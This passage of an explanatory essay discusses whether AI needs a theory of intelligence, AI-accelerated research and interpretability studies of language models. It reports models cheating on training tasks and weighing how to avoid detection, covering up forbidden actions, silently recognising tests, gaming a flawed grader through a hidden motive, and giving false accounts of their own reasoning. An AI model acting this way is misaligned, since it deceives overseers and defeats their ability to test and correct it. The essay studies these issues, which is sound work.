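Readers still disagree about how wrong he was. His defenders point out that he wrote that the belief in building AI without understanding it "is not necessarily false", and that he mainly objected that people had no good reason for their confidence. This is accurate but too generous. He granted that only two of the five methods on his list could work, and running the best neural networks on a computer as powerful as a brain was not one of them. Anyone who took his advice in 2008 would have avoided the approach that succeeded.

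He still holds his other objection, that people cannot predict a good outcome from an AI they do not understand. In a 2023 TED talk he described modern AI as huge tables of numbers that people nudge towards better performance "until they inexplicably start working". The success of neural networks makes this worry more pressing, because their builders did not need a theory of intelligence, which would have helped them predict what the AI would do.

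Hanson was partly right in their debate. He thought AI researchers had spent too much effort on clever designs for systems that were "starved for content", and language models improved enormously once they were trained on much of what people have written. But a short learning rule was enough to gather that content from raw text, which he had not expected.

### Could a theory still be necessary?

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat (2025) argues that models look clever because people have already done the hard part. He lists seventeen things that people supply, including the training text, the structure of the network, the choice of problems and the prompt, while the machine only adjusts its weights. He concludes that general intelligence will take discoveries that nobody has made yet.

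Roitblat's main example is the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. A computer could try every arrangement. But a person may notice that each domino covers one light and one dark square, while the missing corners are the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes cannot cover them all, and the same idea settles the question for a board of any size. Roitblat thinks current models can repeat such insights when someone has published them but cannot have new ones.

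The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against that last claim. Mathematicians had looked for one for more than 160 years, so there was no solution to copy, and the Lean community refers to the proof's "new ideas". Because Alpöge guided Claude, it is hard to say how many of those ideas were Claude's.

Another part of Roitblat's argument still holds. He distinguishes well-structured problems, which have a definite test for a solution, from problems where someone must first decide what the question is. Proving a stated theorem in Lean is about as well-structured as a problem can be. Designing a good test of AI is a problem of the second kind, and METR's staff found nothing they could use on that task. Roitblat also warns that a good score never shows how a model got it. A company could have trained its model on thousands of similar games before testing it on ARC-AGI-3, and outsiders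 would struggle to tell whether its score came from that practice or from a general ability to learn rules.

In *Creative Blocks* (2012), the physicist David Deutsch argues that a computer can in principle do anything a brain can, so the obstacle cannot be hardware. He thinks general AI requires a philosophical breakthrough, a theory of how minds create new explanations. Without one, he says, expecting general AI is like expecting skyscrapers to fly if people build them tall enough.

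He supports this with an argument about specifications. A programmer can write down exactly what a temperature converter should do. But suppose you want a program that explains dark matter, and you give the programmer a list of acceptable explanations. If the program prints one of them, it has discovered nothing, because you already knew the explanation. He concludes that the programmer has to know how to write a program that creates explanations, which requires the theory.

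The argument does not account for recognising an answer without already having it. Lean contains no list of acceptable proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, but it can check any proof someone gives it. Training, like evolution, does not need such a list. It needs only a check of this kind, and the search can then find things that the programmer did not know and the checker did not contain.

Explaining dark matter is harder than proving the Riemann hypothesis in one respect, because no program can check a physical explanation. People judge it by whether it makes sense of what they already know, and by experiments that may take decades. If language models stall at this kind of work but keep improving at everything that can be tested quickly, Deutsch will have been right about something important. So far, Kinniment and colleagues find that the models are also improving on tasks that are hard to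 score.

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues claim to have proved mathematically that this approach cannot work in practice. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) imagines an engineer who has perfect data about how people behave and can use any possible learning method. The engineer wants a program that imitates people at least slightly better than chance. The paper argues that no method can find one efficiently. As situations get more complicated, the time needed grows so fast that all the computers in the world would not be enough. The paper concludes that AI built in the near future will be at best a decoy that superficially resembles human thought.

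If a result like this applied to the real problem, it would explain why more data and hardware can't replace insight. But Michael Guerzhoy pointed out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. It in effect allows almost any pattern of situations and responses, including patterns designed to be unlearnable. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, with a lot of structure that a suitable network could exploit.

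In simple mathematical models of protein folding, finding a chain's most stable shape is intractable if one has to solve every possible case. DeepMind's AlphaFold nevertheless predicts the shapes of most real proteins well, because evolution kept chains that fold reliably. The theorem is also about behaving like a person, which a machine doesn't have to do to outperform people. AlphaZero, for example, won at chess with moves that surprised grandmasters.

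None of the three arguments shows that people need a theory of intelligence to build a machine that surpasses them. The evidence doesn't yet show that they can build one without such a theory either, because existing models still fall short exactly where Roitblat and Deutsch would expect. But models have since passed some of the limits that the two predicted for machines built without new insight into intelligence.

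### AI that does AI research

Yudkowsky once summarized part of his case as a question: if computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, what happens when computers are doing the research? Hanson replied that a machine could improve itself rapidly only if there were a long series of powerful insights close together. Twenty insights that each doubled the machine's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, but he thought even that would be nowhere near enough. He found no sign of such a series in the AI research he had seen.

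Trial and measurement can also improve AI systems without powerful insights. A hundred changes that each make training 2% more efficient multiply its efficiency by about seven (1.02<sup>100</sup> ≈ 7.2). An AI system can propose a change, train a small model, keep the change if the error falls, and start again. It needs no more theory of intelligence for this than human engineers have, and it can keep running many experiments at once.

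Some evidence suggests that current models are good at this sort of work. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with the help of either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they worked roughly 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered only one task, which had a very clear measure of success.

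METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, partly because of how well it sped up the training of a small language model. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

METR studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic and, according to Newsroom America, concluded that the factor might be about two. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

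The overall gain may stay modest for a while. Suppose a program can score 70% of the work in a research project, and AI does that part ten times faster. The other 30% depends on judgement and takes as long as before, so the whole project takes 37% of the original time, making it 2.7 times faster. Even if the first part took no time, the project would be only 3.3 times faster. To go beyond that, AI has to speed up the other 30% too.

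Trial and measurement also becomes expensive when only a large experiment can give the answer, so a laboratory can train thousands of small models but very few at full size. Scaling laws help by letting researchers predict a large model's error from the errors of small ones. But the transformer's advantage grew with scale, and a search that tested ideas only on tiny networks might have rejected it. A good theory could predict which ideas will matter at full size, which is one benefit Simon and colleagues hope for. It would be a theory of training rather than of intelligence, and AI systems might help find it.

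Somebody also has to decide what to measure. Predicting text was a fortunate choice because so many abilities help with it. Once models score close to 100% on the available tests, further progress requires new tests that reward the right things, and METR's staff found the models no use for designing tests. If AI systems take over test design before they are good at it, they could become very good at raising a score that no longer has much to do with intelligence, or with what people want from it.

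## What can be learned by looking inside a trained model

A test score shows how often a model succeeds, but not how it does so. The model's builders can investigate further because they have every weight and can record every number the network calculates while producing an answer. Interpretability research tries to work out from these numbers what a trained network computes. If it succeeds, people will come to understand these networks after building them, just as they developed thermodynamics after building steam engines.

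In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the difference between what models can do and what anyone can explain the "interpretability gap". They warn that it may widen as models grow.

### Features, connections and interventions

In the mid-2010s, researchers who inspected networks trained on text by hand found single neurons that kept track of quotation marks or the length of a line, though nobody had designed them to. But a typical neuron in a language model responds to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is that a network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons, which it also uses for other concepts.

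Suppose a network represents three concepts with two neurons. "Cat" is an activity of 1 in the first neuron, "car" is 1 in the second, and "Peru" is 0.7 in both. If both neurons are at 0.7, the text could be about Peru, or partly about cats and partly about cars. Peru is the better guess if most texts involve only a few concepts, because it explains the activity with one concept instead of two.

Researchers automate this guess. They train a second network to reproduce what the first one's neurons do, using a long list of possible *features*, and training penalizes the network for using many at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, with 30 million features. To find out what a feature stands for, they read text that activates it. Some features respond to a particular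 word, and others to something more abstract, such as a sentiment or a step in an argument.

The researchers then trace how the features affect one another. A feature's contribution to another is roughly its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection, so a feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.5 adds 1. The researchers calculate these contributions for a single piece of text, delete the small ones and group features with similar meanings to produce a diagram of the steps that led to the answer.

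For example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model memorised a similar sentence. In the diagram, the features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A weaker shortcut also goes straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes.

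The diagram describes the second network, which only approximates the original model, so the researchers have to check it by interfering with the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, since a memorised sentence about Dallas would contain nothing about Sacramento.

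The same method gave a less expected result with poetry. The model had to follow a line ending in "grab it" with a line that rhymed, and it ended that line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Knowing how the model was trained would not have been enough to predict this planning, because a model rewarded for predicting one token at a time might be expected to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with it 70% of the time. They found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their features did not capture the plan.

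### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how the model adds two-digit numbers in a single step, without writing out its working. For 36 + 59, it ran two calculations in parallel:

| | Rough size of the answer | Last digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One number is near 36 and the other near 60 | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

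The two results give the answer only when combined. The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. The rough calculation therefore only has to be accurate to within about five.

The model calculates the last digit of a sum as if from a memorised table, and one feature responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. That feature is also active in texts that are not obviously sums. In a list of scientific references, it helped the model predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model had apparently learned roughly when the journal began, and adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the model was adding, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

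They then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school but not the one they had seen the model use. They traced the answer again within this conversation and found the same parallel calculations.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but it learned to add through whatever weight changes reduced its errors. Nothing in training required the two to agree. The study covers one small model answering in one word, and a model that writes out its working may well carry the 1. But the reason for the mismatch applies to language models generally, and it fits the earlier finding that they predict their own behaviour poorly.

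A machine can therefore do a task well while giving a false account of how it does it. If the same is true of harder tasks, a machine could surpass people at most things without containing a correct model of its own intelligence. If asked how it thinks, such a machine would mostly repeat what people have written about thinking.

A later study, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), suggests that models can report some of what happens inside them, much as people can describe a plan or a mental image but not how their brains adjust their posture. The study found a small, changing set of unspoken words that name the concepts a model is working with. The model can report these words, hold on to them and use them in silent reasoning. It might therefore be able to report that it is thinking of Texas, but not how it arrived at that thought. According to a set of commentaries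 by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, some of the findings were reproduced on another model by Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models.

A machine could use the researchers' tools on its own weights to learn more about itself. It would be studying itself from the outside, as a neurologist might study a scan of her own brain.

### The chip that played Donkey Kong

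Complete access to a system does not guarantee that anyone will understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the methods of neuroscience to study the MOS 6502, a computer chip that engineers understand completely. The chip was used in early home computers and is a close relative of the one in Atari's games console. It has 3,510 transistors, or tiny electrical switches. Another group had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced every connection, so it was possible to simulate the chip and record the state of every transistor and wire.

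The chip's "behaviours" were three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording first removed the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might destroy a small piece of brain, and checked whether each game would still start:

| Effect of removing the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One or two games fail | 385 |
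| All three games fail | 1,560 |

Each transistor belongs to some small circuit, such as one that adds two digits. Disabling some transistors stopped only Donkey Kong, because that game needs their circuits in order to start. A careless researcher might wrongly conclude that these transistors specialise in Donkey Kong.

Other methods were misleading in similar ways. A few transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last dot on the screen, although none of them directly controlled that brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method that reduced all the activity to six patterns correctly found the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but it did not show how the chip computes.

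An engineer would instead explain that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers to an arithmetic unit and stores the result. Each of these parts is made of smaller circuits, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy.

Benster calls the article controversial in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, and there are fair objections to it. Brains differ from chips, and starting a game uses only a small part of what a chip can do. Jonas and Kording admit that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Even so, the chip ought to have been easier to understand than a brain, because it had only one kind of transistor and no randomness, and there was no limit on the experiments.

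The simulation gives a little support to the porting argument, because a map of the connections and a model of one kind of switch were enough to run the games. The map alone did not explain the games.

Like Jonas and Kording, AI researchers can record everything and change anything, but they have learned to ask more precise questions. Replacing Texas with California tests an explanation more strictly than removing Texas does, because the explanation has to predict a particular new answer. The chip study is still a reason not to assume that many correct findings about parts will add up to an explanation of the whole.

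### How much can researchers explain?

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the texts they tried, and even then they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The diagrams include "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, for everything the second network fails to reproduce. They also leave unexplained the model's attention, the part that moves information between words, so they may show that a piece of information mattered but not why the model moved it.

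Most good explanations also come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and few have led to better performance, according to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026). Such tasks are much simpler than the work of an AI agent that spends a day on a software project and reacts to whatever happens.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, is much more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. One famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cats and cars, which seemed to show that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that the two have in common. He also thinks neurons develop in ways that look arbitrary only afterwards. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then learned "diy",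 and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all.

In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job (counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately). Another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable. He credits the improvement to better tools and newer models, and cautions that the exact percentage depends on what counts as a single job.

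Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, includes two less enthusiastic reactions. Christopher Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings.

The figures of 90% and 0.01% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is about single neurons, but a model's abilities depend on how billions of connections combine those neurons. Similarly, engineers know exactly what each transistor in the chip does, but that knowledge was of little help to Jonas and Kording's methods.

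### What laboratories use the tools for

Two of the leading teams have turned away from trying to explain a whole model. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems on which it could measure progress. Nanda had already explained why in an interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, where he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that he did not expect robust guarantees from it.

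Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives two main reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more. Models have also broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

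One of the newer tools turns a network's activity directly into English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains how it works:

1. Researchers record the list of numbers that represents a model's activity at one moment.
2. A copy of the model turns the numbers into a short text.
3. A second copy sees only the text and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
4. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

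The text must contain information about the numbers, or the second copy could not reconstruct them. Anthropic has used the tool to check models before releasing them. In one case, a model had cheated on a training task, and the texts suggested that it was considering how to avoid detection. In another, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the texts helped researchers find the training data responsible.

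Anthropic also tested the tool on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive, which produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated or human investigator has to work out the single motive behind these habits without seeing the training data. Investigators with the tool succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The tool helped, but investigators who used it still failed at least 85% of the time, even though they knew there was something to find.

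The texts also sometimes mention phrases that the model never read. Those errors are easy to check, but the texts may be just as wrong about the model's reasoning, which is harder to check. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, notes that the tool's training began with examples in which another model generated text meant to sound like a model's thoughts. The texts therefore read like an inner voice partly because of how the tool was trained. Anthropic treats them as clues and looks for other evidence before relying on them.

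### Why safety may need more understanding than building does

Engineers could build language models without knowing how the finished networks work. The argument that safety does require that knowledge runs roughly as follows:

1. Training selects a model for how it behaves in training.
2. Many different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour there.
3. Some of these mechanisms would behave differently in new situations.
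4. Good behaviour so far does not reveal which mechanism the model has.
5. Builders who cannot identify the mechanism therefore cannot reliably predict what the model will do in new situations.

Here, a machine "wants" a result if it has a mechanism that steers its actions towards that result. One model might be honest because something in it favours true answers, and another because something in it favours answers that its examiners will approve of. Both would get full marks as long as the examiners could spot a lie. They would behave differently on questions too hard for the examiners to check, which are the questions people would most want a more intelligent machine to help with.

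The argument does not require builders to predict every action. Deep Blue's designers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would play to win at chess and do nothing else. They knew this because they had written the part of the program that made it do so, whereas nobody wrote the corresponding part of a language model.

Anthropic similarly explains its research by saying that it is hard to reason about a network's safety without knowing what happens inside it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. People keep finding them, but Amodei points out that they can only do so by trying them, so nobody can tell how many are left. If a company could see well enough inside a model, it might be able to block them all systematically.

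### Testing, as with drugs

*Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Amodei's view that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", but medicine is an obvious counterexample. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They could do so because many patients had taken it and someone had recorded the results. By this reasoning, a company could treat a model the same way, testing it thoroughly, releasing it gradually and watching for side effects.

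Much of this is sensible, and there are currently few alternatives. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very probably miss some dangerous reasoning, so finding none is only weak evidence that a model is safe. But the comparison with drugs fails in several ways.

Language models can often tell when they are being tested, and they do not always say so. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has the chance to do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files. In 16% of cases, the texts from the tool showed signs that the model had recognised the test, although it never wrote that it had. The figure was 26% on a widely used set of programming problems and less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that the tool does not produce these signs indiscriminately, though such conversations also differ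 from tests in subject. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, it may not behave as well in real use.

Testing is also poor at finding rare failures. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, since a model that bad would pass them all about 5% of the time. With 100 million conversations a day, that would mean 30,000 failures a day. This is tolerable for most failures, which the company can correct as users report them, but not when a single failure could be a disaster.

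The most serious difference between drug trials and AI tests is that a drug trial uses the same kind of patients who will later take the drug. Nobody can run a realistic trial of a machine powerful enough to escape human control, because the machine would have to be able to escape during the trial. Testers have to use weaker machines or simulated power and hope that the results carry over. The case for understanding rests mainly on machines that do not exist yet, and people who expect AI to stay well below that level of power can reasonably be satisfied with testing.

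### A copied brain with familiar motives

People already live among other people, whose intelligence nobody can explain. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an essay on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, observes that your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain can. An accurate copy of a human brain would presumably want much the same things as the original, and people have a lot of practice at judging what others want. Copying a brain might therefore be a safer way to build an intelligence that nobody understands than training or simulated evolution.

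This would be a real advantage, but familiar motives can still be dangerous. People commit fraud and start wars, and societies can limit the damage partly because no individual is much more powerful than everyone else. That might not be true of a copy that ran a hundred times faster than its original and had a thousand duplicates. People would also have no practice at judging someone in its circumstances, and small errors in the copying could change its emotions in ways nobody intended. Making it more intelligent than a person would mean altering it, and each alteration would make comparisons with ordinary people less reliable.

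Nobody can yet copy a brain. Language models seem familiar because they learned from human writing, but the addition study shows why this is a poor substitute for copying a brain. The model's explanation of its sum was exactly what a person would have said, but it did not match how the model had computed the answer.

### Is there a theory to find?

If safety does need understanding, it matters whether such understanding is possible. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* argues that it is, at least in principle. Chemistry and physics can account for life, though many scientists once believed they never could. Intelligence also shows regularities, which suggests that there is something general to discover. The brains that evolved to make stone axes later designed nuclear reactors, without evolving a special region for reactors. Some people with amnesia repeat the same joke in the same words, so some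 repeatable process must be producing it. Researchers have already made progress, for example by defining precisely what makes one hypothesis simpler than another.

The reactors are the best of these reasons, since they show that one set of mechanisms can handle tasks that evolution never selected for. The repeated joke is weaker evidence, because a process can produce the same result every time without being simple. A large office program does the same thing whenever someone presses the same key, but it may take millions of lines of code to explain why.

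The essay concedes that a short, complete description of how a language model works may not exist, because the machinery behind a single habit could be in a thousand places. It compares this to a burning log. Nobody will ever predict which splinter becomes the first ember to float away, but chemists understand fire well enough to start it, control it and put it out.

Hanson's view that a mind may be a mass of details is less hopeful. A typesetting program can stay compact if it makes its users learn strict rules, but a word processor that lets people put anything anywhere on the page needs far more code. A general intelligence is like the word processor, because it has to deal with a world that does not follow a designer's rules. On this view, what a network has learned would have no short description, even though its learning rule does.

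For safety, much depends on how the network stores a machine's motives. If they are in a compact part of the network, builders could check them without understanding everything else the machine knows. If they are scattered among the details, a general theory may be little help with any particular machine.

The evidence so far is mixed. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model with a hidden motive similar to the one in Anthropic's later test. The model had learned to seek high scores from the flawed program that grades answers during training, including through habits it had not been trained to have. For example, when asked for a poem, it would add a second one about writing the first. The researchers found a group of features representing the program's flaws that was active in every conversation. In one example, suppressing these features cut the chance of the second poem from about 48% to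 12%, which suggests that a fairly small part of the network was driving the habit.

The same features explained less of the model's recommendation of chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Suppressing them made the model recommend vegetables instead, but most of the influence towards chocolate came through paths that did not involve them. Training had also built the habit of recommending chocolate directly into the model's general knowledge of recipes.
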